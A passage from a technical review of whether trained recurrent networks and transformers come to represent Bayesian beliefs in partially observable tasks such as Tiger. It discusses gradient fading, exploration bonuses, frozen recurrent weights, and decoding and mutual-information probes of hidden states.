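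The result also doesn't show what an LSTM can represent. Agarwal and colleagues call their classification a "structural theorem", but they support the part about LSTMs only with experiments, and they state that their conclusions describe what each architecture achieved under standard training. They used the same optimiser settings for all architectures and stacked nine LSTM layers. They attribute the LSTM's failure to "fixed gating", but an LSTM's gates depend on both the input and the previous state, whereas Mamba's depend only on the layer's input. Mamba's success doesn't conflict with the theorem about state tracking, because the sequences were short and random transitions make old observations matter less and less.

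There is direct evidence against the general claim that LSTMs can't carry a belief forward. To match the exact predictor on Genewein and colleagues' coins with changing biases, an LSTM had to discount old evidence as the bias changed. Foucault, Meyniel and Ostojic (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, likewise found that small gated networks predict accurately in several changing environments, and they identify gating as one of three mechanisms that make this possible. Lambrechts and colleagues' experiments with GRUs and LSTMs on control tasks are also evidence against the claim. The failure in the 2025 comparison is best read as evidence about updates whose rules are given in the input. Training the same LSTM on a single, fixed hidden Markov model would test whether the failure extends further.

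## Whether training finds the optimal update

An LSTM can store a single bit for 50 steps by keeping a cell's forget gate near 1, but training doesn't always find that solution. In one test in Lambrechts's thesis, an agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor showing whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end, and must turn the correct way when it arrives 50 steps later. With four irrelevant variables added to the task, LSTMs didn't reach a near-optimal reward, although some related gated networks did.

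### How the learning signal fades

Take a network whose state is a single number:

$$h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

Over 100 steps, the network multiplies a small change in its state by $w^{100}$, and backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the same factor. This factor is about 0.00003 for $w = 0.9$ and about 13,800 for $w = 1.1$. To keep it between one half and two, $w$ has to be between about 0.993 and 1.007.

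If the signal explodes, one training step can move the weights so far that the network loses what it had learned. Engineers prevent this by clipping, which means scaling down any gradient above a set size. Vanishing is harder to repair because the gradient adds up contributions from all earlier steps, and those from long ago are much smaller than the recent ones. Scaling up the whole gradient wouldn't correct this imbalance, since it would magnify both equally.

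Many training procedures also cut the chain on purpose. Truncated backpropagation carries the error back through only the last $K$ steps, which limits the computation and makes both problems rarer. With $K = 20$ and a cue 50 steps before the decision, the weights get no credit for storing the cue. The state still flows forward across the cut, so the readout can learn to use the cue if it happens to survive. If it doesn't, the loss levels off and the gradient doesn't reflect that a better memory would help. Lambrechts thinks truncation probably prevents networks from learning long dependencies efficiently.

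A fading signal does no harm when the optimal update forgets just as fast. In the single tanh unit that nearly solves Tiger with a moving tiger, each step multiplies the signal by at most 0.8, so less than 1.2 per cent of it remains after 20 steps. But a sound from 20 steps ago carries almost no information about where the tiger is now. Fading is a problem when the optimal update would keep information for much longer than the untrained network does.

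### Starting with a memory in place

Gates help only if they start at suitable values. An LSTM computes its forget gate by applying the logistic function to a weighted sum plus a bias $b$. If the sum and the bias are both zero, the gate is 0.5, and only about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ of the signal remains after 100 steps. If the bias is instead $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, the gate is 0.99, and 37 per cent remains. Chrono initialisation, a method by Tallec and Ollivier, sets the initial biases to suit long dependencies.

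Lambrechts et al. studied a different property of the untrained network, its number of stable states. A unit that receives no input and follows $h_t = \tanh(w\,h_{t-1})$ always drifts back to zero when $w$ is between 0 and 1. When $w = 2$, it settles at $+0.957$ or $-0.957$, depending on which side of zero it started, so it can store one bit indefinitely. A network is multistable if it can settle in at least two different stable states for a given constant input.

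They found that most standard recurrent cells have only one stable state when training begins, and that learning on tasks with long delays generally starts once that number increases. They therefore developed a "warmup", which takes a few gradient steps before ordinary training to increase a differentiable measure of how many stable states the network can reach from the states that typical inputs produce. Warmed-up networks learned faster and performed better on recall, classification and reinforcement-learning tasks with long delays. According to the thesis, chrono initialisation also increases the number of stable states, as do bistable recurrent cells, which are designed to give individual units two stable states.

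It isn't obvious why this works. At the stable value of the unit with $w = 2$, each factor in the gradient is $2(1 - 0.957^2)$, or about 0.17, so the error signal vanishes faster than with $w = 0.9$, even though the bit never fades. A plausible explanation is that the state still holds the bit at the end of the delay, so the readout can learn to use it without a gradient that reaches back through the delay.

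Stable states reduce precision. Seven would be enough for the best Tiger agent in a single round. But in one of the thesis's tests, the network receives a random real number and has to reproduce it many steps later, and most real numbers fall between the stable states. Warmup sometimes reduced precision, so the thesis proposes using two recurrent parts side by side and warming up only one. An agent that needs finely graded beliefs over long periods would face the same conflict between stability and precision.

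### Learning to look for information

In a task like Tiger, the agent also has to learn to collect evidence. Gathering information increases reward only if the agent can use it, but the agent can learn to use information only by gathering some.

A simplified Tiger agent makes this circle explicit. Let $q$ be the probability that it listens once before opening a door, and let $m$ be the probability that, having listened, it opens the door that the sound favours. An agent that ignores the sound has $m = \tfrac12$. The expected result of a round is

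$$J = -45 + q\,\big[\,77\,(m - \tfrac12) - 1\,\big],$$

where $-45$ is the expected result of opening a random door. The slopes that training follows are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 77\,(m-\tfrac12) - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial m} = 77\,q.$$

An agent that ignores what it hears scores better by listening less, because every sound lowers the score by a point. If it never listens, changing $m$ doesn't affect its score. Listening raises the score only when $m$ exceeds 0.513.

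In ordinary Tiger the agent escapes the trap easily, because the slope for $m$ is steep unless the agent hardly ever listens. The trap becomes serious when there is a delay between the sound and the choice of door. Suppose the training signal for $m$ is multiplied by $\rho$ on its way back to the sound, and training moves $q$ and $m$ in proportion to their slopes, with both starting at one half. Solving the two equations shows that if $\rho$ is below about 0.0007, the agent stops listening before it learns to use what it hears. If each step of delay multiplies the signal by 0.9, a delay of 70 steps is enough for this to happen.

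Random exploration weakens the trap, because an agent that occasionally listens for no reason keeps getting chances to learn what the sounds mean. Researchers sometimes design the exploration to give the agent a lot of help. In Lambrechts's corridor, the exploring agent moved towards the treasure's end half the time, a policy he describes as tailored to that maze.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested how far exploration can make up for a weak learning signal. They trained five kinds of recurrent network and a memoryless one with a policy-gradient method, with and without a bonus for novelty. The main bonus, E3B, is

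$$b_t = \phi(o_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\,\phi(o_t), \qquad C_t = \sum_{i \le t}\phi(o_i)\phi(o_i)^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $\phi$ turns an observation into a vector of features and $C$ resets with each episode. If the features simply identified the agent's location, the bonus would be $1/(n+\lambda)$ after $n$ earlier visits, so it would fall each time the agent returned. The bonus depends only on observations, never on the network's state.

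There were three tasks:

- **Hidden path.** The agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the whole episode.
- **Cue.** The agent has to look at an object near the start and choose a branch accordingly at a distant junction. It sees only a three-by-three area, so it must go and find the object. Guessing at the junction succeeds half of the time.
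- **Recital.** The environment shows ten symbols on a fixed schedule, and the agent has to repeat them in reverse order.

The table gives success rates when the agent received a reward only at the end:

| Network | Hidden path | With E3B | Cue | With E3B | Recital | With E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
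| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Memoryless | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the cue task, training on reward alone failed to find a good solution that the LSTM was capable of learning. After 20 million steps it was still performing at chance, whereas with the bonus the same LSTM succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Seeking the cue was a large part of the difficulty, because the LSTM reached 0.76 without the bonus when a wider view showed the object without a search. In the recital, where the agent has nothing to seek, the bonus made almost no difference.

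On the hidden path, the bonus helped RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, both linear recurrent designs, far more than it helped the GRU and LSTM. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to representational capacity. The experiment doesn't establish that, because they trained every network with the same settings, and different settings might have suited the GRU and LSTM better.

They also changed the rewards on the hidden path without changing the best policy. When each step off the path carried a penalty of 1/128 of a point, the success rate of every network without a novelty bonus fell to zero. The agents learned to stay on known safe squares, much as the simplified Tiger agent learns to stop listening. Either of two novelty bonuses restored the better networks to their earlier success rates, even though one bonus was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty per step.

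More frequent reward didn't necessarily help. A small reward for re-entering familiar squares reduced the recurrent networks' success without a bonus to between 0.02 and 0.07. A reward for progress along the path, which depends on remembering it, raised RetNet's success from 0.16 to 0.75. These results measure only behaviour, so they don't show how the successful networks represented the path.

### What theory guarantees

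For a restricted class of functions, there is a proof that ordinary training works. In 2019, Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?*, studied a plain recurrent network with many more units than the task requires. Earlier work had shown that extra units help such networks to fit their training data, but gave no guarantee for new data. The class consists of functions whose output at step $j$ has the form

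$$F_j(x) = \sum_{i<j}\sum_{r} \Phi_{i,j,r}\big(\langle w_{i,j,r},\, x_i\rangle\big),$$

where each $\Phi$ is smooth. Each earlier input contributes its own term. That term can depend on the positions $i$ and $j$, but not on the values of the other inputs.

This covers more Bayesian inference than one might expect. In ordinary Tiger, the log-odds are a sum with one term per sound. Laplace's rule for coins also qualifies, because after $n$ tosses

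$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{1}{n+2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_i}{n+2},$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Tiger with a moving tiger falls outside the class. Once there are three or more sounds, the weight of an early sound in the correct belief depends on what the agent heard next.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that if the network is wide enough, stochastic gradient descent brings the average loss on new sequences to within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best loss in the class. The number of training sequences needed grows polynomially with their length for simple functions and almost polynomially for others such as the logistic function. They train only the recurrent weights and leave the input and output weights at their random initial values. Their proof treats the network's output as nearly linear in the changes to its weights, which is accurate only near the random starting point.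 A network could satisfy the theorem without developing anything like a compact count. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain a target for every output, and an agent that has to find out whether listening is worthwhile doesn't have these targets.

For learning from reward, the convergence proof by Seyedsalehi and colleagues covers only learning values while the state update stays fixed. It requires a finite memory and finitely many hidden states and actions. The step size for each pair of memory state and action must shrink in inverse proportion to the number of visits to that pair. The agent must also explore with a fixed policy that settles into a unique long-run pattern, in which every combination of hidden state, observation, memory state and action keeps occurring.

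The estimates then converge, with probability one, to the optimal values of an imaginary problem in which the memory states are the true states of the world, and the rewards and transitions are averages over what the agent encountered while exploring.

The optimal policy of the imaginary problem can be bad in the real one. One example is Tiger in endless rounds with a discount factor of 0.95, played by an agent with the three memory states "left", "unsure" and "right". The agent moves one state towards the side each sound comes from and returns to "unsure" when it opens a door. If it seldom opens a door while exploring, most visits to "left" come after many sounds. The tiger is on the left in 97.0 per cent of all visits to that state, so the agent learns that opening the right-hand door from there earns 6.68 points on average. When it acts on these values, it opens a door after a single sound,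 when the correct belief is only 0.85 and the expected result is −6.5 points. It then loses an average of 3.75 points per step, while an agent that only listened would lose 1.

If the agent had opened doors eagerly while exploring, it would have learned never to open one. The state update is the same in both cases, but the values converge to different limits. A more detailed memory would remove the problem. Seyedsalehi and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm that learns the state update and the values in parallel also converges.

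Experiments by Seyedsalehi and colleagues suggest how much the training signal for the state update matters. In their agent, only predictions of rewards and observations trained the state update, and Q-learning trained the rest. In R2D2, the error in the estimated values trained both parts. R2D2 scored zero on seven of 22 gridworld tasks. The predictive agent, which received no exploration bonus, scored above zero on six of those seven, including 0.93 on a task where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. R2D2 was often slightly ahead on the easier tasks. Seyedsalehi and colleagues explain the difference this way: a good representation maps many equivalent histories to the same state, so a rare reward after one of them improves the value estimates for all of them.

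### Agents with an untrained state update

Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, removed the problem of training the state update by not training it. They gave the recurrent units random weights and kept them frozen, while the layers around them learned from reward. They compared frozen and trained versions of a GRU and of a linear recurrent unit (LRU), whose state follows

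$$h_t = \Lambda h_{t-1} + B\,o_t$$

with a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ of complex numbers. Each entry of the state is a fading sum of past inputs with its own rate of decay.

| Test | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym memory tasks, 18 settings | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Simulated robots, 7 settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| Games seen as images, 4 tasks | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |
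| Longest delay with perfect recall of one bit | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 |

The first three rows are average returns. POPGym is a benchmark of small tasks with hidden information, such as repeating a symbol from earlier in the episode or balancing a pole without seeing how fast it moves. On POPGym, the frozen LRU matched the trained one, and the frozen GRU kept 88.7 per cent of the trained GRU's return. A network without memory averaged about zero, so the tasks required memory.

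Much of the performance came from the trained layers. A learned layer first transforms the observation. A mixing layer follows each recurrent unit and applies a learned linear map, normalises the result and passes it through a nonlinear function. A multi-layer readout then estimates the value of each action. When Wang and colleagues froze the mixing layers as well, the average fell from 0.464 to 0.392 for the LRU and from 0.386 to 0.341 for the GRU. Because the input layer learns, such an agent can still control to some extent what enters its memory, but it can't learn how to combine a new input with the contents of the state.

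The recall test is easy for a frozen memory. The agent sees the bit at the first step and then only zeros, so nothing interferes with the stored bit. An entry of the LRU's state that decays by 1 per cent per step still has about 8 per cent of its initial size after 256 steps, and the sign of the original bit remains readable. Tasks that require the agent to overwrite an old fact with a new one are a harder test of memory.

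The near-tie on POPGym also needs qualification. In three of the 18 settings, every network, including the one without memory, scored about 0.50. The frozen LRU's small lead comes from a single setting in which both versions did badly and results varied widely between runs. Without that setting, the trained LRU leads 0.515 to 0.501. In the games seen as images, the frozen agents' initial learning rate was six times that of the trained agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

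Even so, these results are evidence about optimisation. A trainable network could leave its recurrent weights where they started, so with perfect training it would never do worse than a frozen one. Wang and colleagues also tested ParalESN, a linear recurrent network designed for fixed random weights. On the hardest version of the pole-balancing task without velocities, it scored 0.98 when frozen and 0.19 when trained. Training had evidently worsened a state update that was already good enough. A more careful choice of learning rate might have prevented this, but the outcome would then depend on the engineer's settings as well as on the reward.

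A high reward doesn't show that a network has converged on a rational state update. When the update is frozen, training can't fit it to the task's probabilities, so any learned inference has to take place in the layers around it. Similarly, the network in Bishop and Bonilla's finite-horizon proof records the observations and does its inference afterwards. A trained network with the same reward may work this way too, or its state may track a belief, and the reward alone isn't enough to tell which.

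Frozen updates seem to fail when the agent has to accumulate evidence. Wang and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj, in which agents with frozen plain networks and frozen GRUs failed two counting tasks and one that required accumulating evidence from towers. A count gives every event the same weight however old it is, whereas a fading trace gives older events less. Tiger also requires equal weighting, so the POPGym results may overstate how well an agent can track beliefs without a trained update. The evidence is thin, however. The 2023 experiments used a single training method, and in the one counting game Wang and colleagues included, all four networks scored between 0.26 and 0.31, whether or not training had adjusted the state update.

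## Whether the hidden states of trained networks are beliefs

Networks with frozen recurrent weights can earn good reward, so finding out whether a trained network tracks a belief requires examining its hidden state, not just its reward. Researchers have decoded beliefs from the state, estimated the mutual information between state and belief, and tested whether the network and a Bayesian agent can simulate each other. Even before training, a network may retain so much of the history that a decoder can recover the belief from its state, so a good result from decoding or mutual information means little without comparison to an untrained network.

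### What an untrained network scores

Take a single unit that receives $+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails and follows

$$h_t = \tfrac12 h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

The unit would make a poor counter, because it gives each toss half the weight of the next. Yet after 20 tosses, each possible sequence leaves the unit at a different value, and these values are at least 0.0000038 apart. A Bayesian's belief about the coin's bias after 20 tosses depends only on $N$, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose an experimenter runs the unit on fair tosses and looks for $N$ in its state.

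The result of decoding depends on the decoder. A common score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the decoder's output explains. A linear decoder reaches only 0.15 here, since the older tosses barely affect $h$. A decoder flexible enough to treat every value of $h$ separately reaches 1, but then the decoder computes the count itself. Adding noise equal to 5 per cent of the unit's usual spread to the state before decoding limits even the most flexible decoder to recovering only about the last five tosses.

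Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. In bits,

$$I(h;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right].$$

The definition doesn't involve a decoder, which sounds like an advantage. But it gives the unit above the highest possible score, because $N$ is a function of $h$, however hard it may be to compute. In practice researchers have to estimate the quantity from samples. Lambrechts and colleagues trained a second network $T$ to maximise

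$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[T(h,b)\big] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(h,b)}\big],$$

which never exceeds the true mutual information (in nats). The network $T$ learns to distinguish states paired with their own beliefs from states paired with beliefs from other histories. The estimate therefore includes only information that $T$ can find, and it depends on the power of $T$ much as decoding depends on the decoder.

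For state-machine simulation, Mikulik and colleagues relaxed the exact definition into something one can measure. They gave the network and the Bayesian agent the same inputs, trained a feedforward network to map one agent's states to the other's, and recorded two errors. The state error is the mean squared distance between the mapped states and the real ones. The output error is the change in predictions or reward when a mapped state takes the place of the original. With the best possible maps, the state errors from network to Bayesian agent and from Bayesian agent to network are

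$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(b \mid h)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(h \mid b)\big].$$

The left-hand error is the part of the belief that the network's state does not determine, so measuring it amounts to nonlinear decoding. The right-hand error is the part of the network's state that the belief does not determine, which is the information the network stores beyond the belief. For the unit that halves its state, the error towards the belief is zero, while the error in the reverse direction is 85 per cent of the unit's variance. Only the reverse map shows that the unit is just storing its inputs.

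### LSTMs that behave like Bayesians

Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. The prediction networks forecast coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from exponential or Gaussian distributions, with new parameters in each episode. The bandit networks chose repeatedly between two arms with unknown payouts. Episodes lasted 20 steps. The layers had 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits, and each task had ten training runs, each starting from different random initial weights.

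The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent. The runs differed early in training but then approached optimal behaviour in much the same way, as one might hope from the theorem about the optimum. Within a run, performance at different points in the episode improved at different stages of training.

The maps from network to Bayesian agent worked well, with almost negligible errors in both state and output. In the reverse direction, the output error was often too large to ignore. Averaging can produce this error even when the two agents behave identically. When the network has two states where the Bayesian agent has one, the map must send that one state to a single point, and the point with the lowest squared error is the average of the two network states. This average, which the network might never enter, may yield a wrong prediction even when both network states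 yield the right one.

So the LSTMs' states seem to contain the information in the Bayesian agent's state, plus details of the history that no longer matter. Mikulik and colleagues suspect the same.

In the bandit tasks, the state error was often no lower after training than before, so a good map from the network's state to the Bayesian one isn't evidence of learning there. Mikulik and colleagues simplified each LSTM's state before fitting the maps, keeping only as many principal components (the directions in which the state varies most) as the Bayesian state has numbers. These components explained a large fraction of the variance, but the errors didn't reflect anything the network stored in the other directions, so the full states may be further from minimal than the errors suggest.

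### What value learning puts into the state

Whether training on reward produces a much poorer state than training on prediction depends on the training method. In the corridor task from Lambrechts's work, a cue at the start shows which way to turn at the far end. An agent needs to remember only that one bit to act optimally, but computing correct action values takes much more information. With a treasure of 4 points, a discount factor of 0.98 and a corridor of 50 steps, the best action has a value of 1.46 at the start and 3.92 one step before the junction. The squares between look identical, so the state has to reflect how far the agent has walked. Position and cue together give 102 situations, which take $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits to distinguish if the agent visits them equally often.

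Lambrechts and colleagues trained five kinds of gated network on this task by Q-learning, with 32-unit hidden states and four runs per kind. The estimated information about the belief in the hidden states rose during training, and the best networks reached about 6.5 bits, nearly the maximum. No network with less than 5 bits earned the highest possible return. This fits the idea that a network must store much more of the belief in its state to learn accurate values than to choose good actions.

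Information about the belief also rose when the corridor was 100 steps long, when the agent's movements randomly slipped, and in two versions of a hiking task. In the hiking task, the agent has to reach a mountain top and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. In the harder version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing. Over the five tasks, the linear correlation between return and information ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. These correlations don't establish that the belief caused the higher return, since further training tends to raise both.

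The information may also have risen because Lambrechts and colleagues sampled histories with the agent's current policy, which changes during training. An agent that stays near the start of the corridor encounters few distinct beliefs, so its state has little information to contain. When it learns to walk to the end, the measured information rises even if its memory hasn't improved. For the GRU, however, they also measured the information on histories from a completely random policy, which stays the same throughout training. The information rose there too, although noisier policies gave lower values. This is the best evidence in the paper that the state update itself changed, because it compares the network with its earlier versions on the same kind of data.

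When they added one or four irrelevant variables to the tasks, information about the relevant part of the belief generally rose during training while information about the irrelevant part fell. Both trends continued in the GRU long after its policy had become optimal, perhaps because its value estimates were still improving. But with four irrelevant variables in the corridor task, the GRU's state still contained more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about them. One of the five network types, the bistable recurrent cell, didn't discard the irrelevant information in the corridor task even with only one irrelevant variable.

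Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, included untrained networks, which a decoding experiment needs as a control. They used tasks from earlier experiments with mice. An odour signals that a liquid reward will arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, and in one version no reward arrives on 10 per cent of trials. In that version, the probability that a reward is still coming falls from 0.9 to about 0.8 if two seconds pass without one, and to zero after 2.8 seconds. The belief consists of 25 numbers because it also tracks the time since the last event. The network, a GRU, takes no actions and learns only to estimate value, which is a single number.

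With 50 units, a linear decoder recovered much more of the belief after training than before:

| Task | Trained, $R^2$ | Untrained, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on every trial | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Reward missing on 10 per cent of trials | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Each figure is an average over 12 networks, and Hennig and colleagues added 5 per cent noise to the states before fitting the decoder. More than half of what the decoder found was available before training. The gain from training is still notable, because a 25-number belief became easier to decode from networks that only had to output one number.

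Hennig and colleagues trained networks with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 units. Two units were enough to estimate value accurately, but a linear decoder recovered much less of the belief from such small networks than from larger ones. The decoder also recovered more from larger untrained networks than from smaller untrained ones. Some of the benefit of size must therefore come from having more random features for the decoder to combine, rather than from the network learning more about the belief.

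How the state changes over time separates trained from untrained networks more reliably. In the version of the task with missing rewards, the belief returns to its resting value 15 steps (3 seconds) after an odour and about 10 steps after a reward. Every trained network's state also took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward. Untrained networks with well-chosen random weights and a trained readout estimated value nearly as well as the trained networks, and a decoder could recover beliefs from their states, but those states took around 200 steps to settle after either event.

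This is good evidence that training fitted the state update to the timing of the task. It is weaker evidence of belief-tracking, because a single inequality between two settling times is easy to satisfy. The two-unit networks also satisfied it, although their states revealed comparatively little about the belief.

A third task shows how closely such a fit can follow the training data. In each block of five trials, the rewards were either all small or all ten times larger, and the network had to infer the size from the last reward. A Bayesian observer would remember the current size indefinitely if it saw nothing further. The trained network's state after a large reward eventually drifted to where it would have been after a small one, but the two states stayed distinct for as long as the longest gap between trials in the training data, which was 65 steps.

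### Adding a predictive loss

If reward doesn't push a network towards a compact belief, prediction might. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, compared two agents with the same layers. In both, a recurrent layer of 256 units leads to a bottleneck of 4 to 16 units, and the agent chooses its action from the bottleneck. Reward trains all of the reward-only agent. In the predictive agent, the bottleneck specifies a Gaussian distribution $q_t$ over a short vector $m_t$, and training adjusts the recurrent layer to increase

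$$\ln p(o_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t) + \ln p(r_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t) - 0.01\, D\big(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This favours accurate predictions of the next observation and reward, and penalises changing the distribution more than the predictions require. Reward trains only the layers that turn the bottleneck into an action.

There were six classes of task, all small enough for the exact Bayesian solution:

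- **Two-armed bandit.** Each arm pays 0 or 1 with its own unknown probability for 40 steps.
- **Changing bandit.** Each arm switches at random between two payout probabilities over 300 steps. Three versions vary the payouts and the switching.
- **Tiger.** The rewards are the usual ones, but the sounds are correct 80 or 70 per cent of the time.
- **Moving tiger.** This is the same game, except that the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step.
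- **Oracle bandit.** One of ten arms pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh arm pays a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a payout of 0.3 identifies arm 3. The agent has six pulls.
- **Hidden goal.** The agent moves a cart along a track towards one of two possible goals and has to infer which from a noisy reward.

The table gives the state error for the map from the Bayesian belief to the bottleneck, multiplied by 100. A high value means that the bottleneck contains a lot besides the belief:

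| Task | Reward-only agent near optimal return? | State error, reward-only | State error, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | yes | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Changing bandit, identical arms | yes | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Changing bandit, different payouts | yes | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Tiger, 80 per cent | yes | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Tiger, 70 per cent | yes | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Moving tiger, 80 per cent | yes | 6.27 | 1.78 |
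| Moving tiger, 70 per cent | no | 7.10 | 2.30 |
| Oracle bandit | no | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Hidden goal | yes | 30.51 | 13.16 |

The predictive agent approached the optimal return everywhere and had the lower state error in every row. The exact ratios between the agents' errors may not mean much, because squared error depends on the scale of the numbers.

The table does not show that reward-only agents lack beliefs, because the map from bottleneck to belief often had a lower error for the reward-only agent than for the predictive agent. The error was 0.08 against 0.31 in Tiger with 80 per cent sounds, for example, and 0.34 against 0.93 in the changing bandit with different payouts. In those tasks the reward-only agent's bottleneck determined the belief at least as precisely but also carried other information, while the predictive agent's was more compact. In the two-armed bandit, the oracle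 bandit and the hidden-goal task, the predictive agent's bottleneck also determined the belief more precisely.

The oracle bandit shows a different kind of failure, in which training didn't reach a solution that earns much more reward. An agent that asks the oracle and then uses the answer earns 25.55 points on average, ignoring discounting, while one that ignores the oracle and searches for the winning arm earns 14.4. The network was large enough to hold the belief that the better strategy requires. The reward-only agent learned to pull the oracle arm first, but it didn't use the answer consistently. Prediction probably helps because it gives each pull a definite target. After a payout of 0.3 from the oracle arm, for instance, arm 3 will pay 5 and arm 7 will pay 1, and the network can learn this from any pull, including a bad one.

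The predictive agent's objective combines prediction with a penalty on changes, so Kuo and colleagues also tested it without the penalty. In most tasks the state error remained below the reward-only agent's, which suggests that prediction accounts for much of the improvement. On the hardest tasks, though, prediction alone wasn't enough. Without the penalty, the output error for the map from belief to bottleneck rose from 3.3 to 59.3 in the oracle bandit, and from 1.8 to 32.1 in the moving-tiger task with 70 per cent sounds, where runs differed widely. Another variant, in which the reward signal also trained the recurrent layer, brought no consistent improvement. A reward-only agent with the same penalty, which is missing from the comparison, would show how compact the state can get without prediction.

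The bottleneck's size seems to matter little once it is large enough. Kuo and colleagues varied it from 1 to 32 dimensions in the oracle bandit. The agent did badly with one or two dimensions, but its errors stayed low with more than two.

Kuo and colleagues also tested whether the better states generalise. Agents trained on the moving tiger with sounds that were 70 per cent accurate played a version with 80 per cent accuracy, without further training. The predictive agent's return was −15.94 and the reward-only agent's was −25.56. The researchers call −15.94 near-optimal and suggest that the predictive agent had captured belief updates common to both versions.

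A simpler possible explanation is that the predictive agent scored well largely through caution. Episodes lasted 30 to 40 steps and the discount factor was 0.95, so an agent that listened at every step and never opened a door would score between −15.7 and −17.4. The training task encourages something close to that policy. When sounds are 70 per cent accurate, even an endless run of them from the left raises the belief that the tiger is there to only 0.924. At that level, opening the right-hand door gains 1.7 points on average, and below 0.909 it loses points. The reward-only agent did worse than constant listening, so it must have opened doors that it should have left shut, but an agent could avoid that mistake without an accurate belief. In a second test, agents trained on an oracle bandit whose winning arm was always among the first five had to adapt to one where it was among the other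 five, and the predictive agent adapted faster.

### Belief geometry in networks that predict the next token

If a hidden Markov model has three hidden states, a belief about them is three probabilities that add up to one, so one can plot it as a point in a triangle, and every observation moves the point. For many hidden Markov models, the points that can occur form a fractal, which one can calculate without looking at any network. Finding the same fractal in a network's activations is more persuasive than a high $R^2$ alone, because the fractal includes fine distinctions between beliefs.

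Shai, Marzen and colleagues found such patterns in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from hidden Markov models, then fitted a linear map from the internal activations to the exact beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal. In some cases the belief was spread over several layers, and the activations contained information about the whole future, not only the next symbol.

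Recurrent networks need a separate test because finding the full belief in a transformer doesn't show how a network might update a belief from its previous state. The transformer result is more surprising, though, since a transformer can look up earlier inputs again. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) studied both recurrent networks and transformers and found largely the same geometry in each.

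Some of their processes have no exact description with finitely many ordinary hidden states, yet a short vector still determines the probabilities of all futures. The networks' activations reflected that vector, which can be updated much like a belief, though its entries needn't be probabilities. An experimenter who looked only for probabilities over a chosen set of hidden states could miss it. All these networks learned from prediction, so the results fit the argument from log loss but aren't evidence about whether reward has the same effect.

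### Whether a network uses the belief

A belief can be present in a network's state without affecting what the network does. Hennig and colleagues' networks with two units estimated value about as well as those with 50, but far more of the belief could be decoded from the states of the larger networks. The extra information can't have been necessary for the task, and decoding it doesn't show whether the readout used it.

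Testing whether a network uses the belief in its hidden state requires changing that state and watching the output. In Tiger, an experimenter could shift the state by the amount that usually follows one more sound from the left, then check whether the agent becomes more likely to open the right-hand door. The output error for the map from belief to network is a limited version of this test, because it gives the readout a state built from the belief alone. In the changing bandits, both of Kuo and colleagues' agents had comparably low output errors at the bottleneck. The layers above it could therefore choose good actions from the belief, and whatever else the reward-only agent had stored there made little difference to its reward. This is evidence about use, but it covers only the final steps from bottleneck to action, not the recurrent update.

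If a decoder recovers the correct belief from a network's state at every step, the network performs Bayesian updating in the weak sense that its successive states can be translated into the successive beliefs. The unit that halves its state also does this, given a powerful enough decoder. A stronger claim would require the state that the network carries forward to be close to a belief itself.

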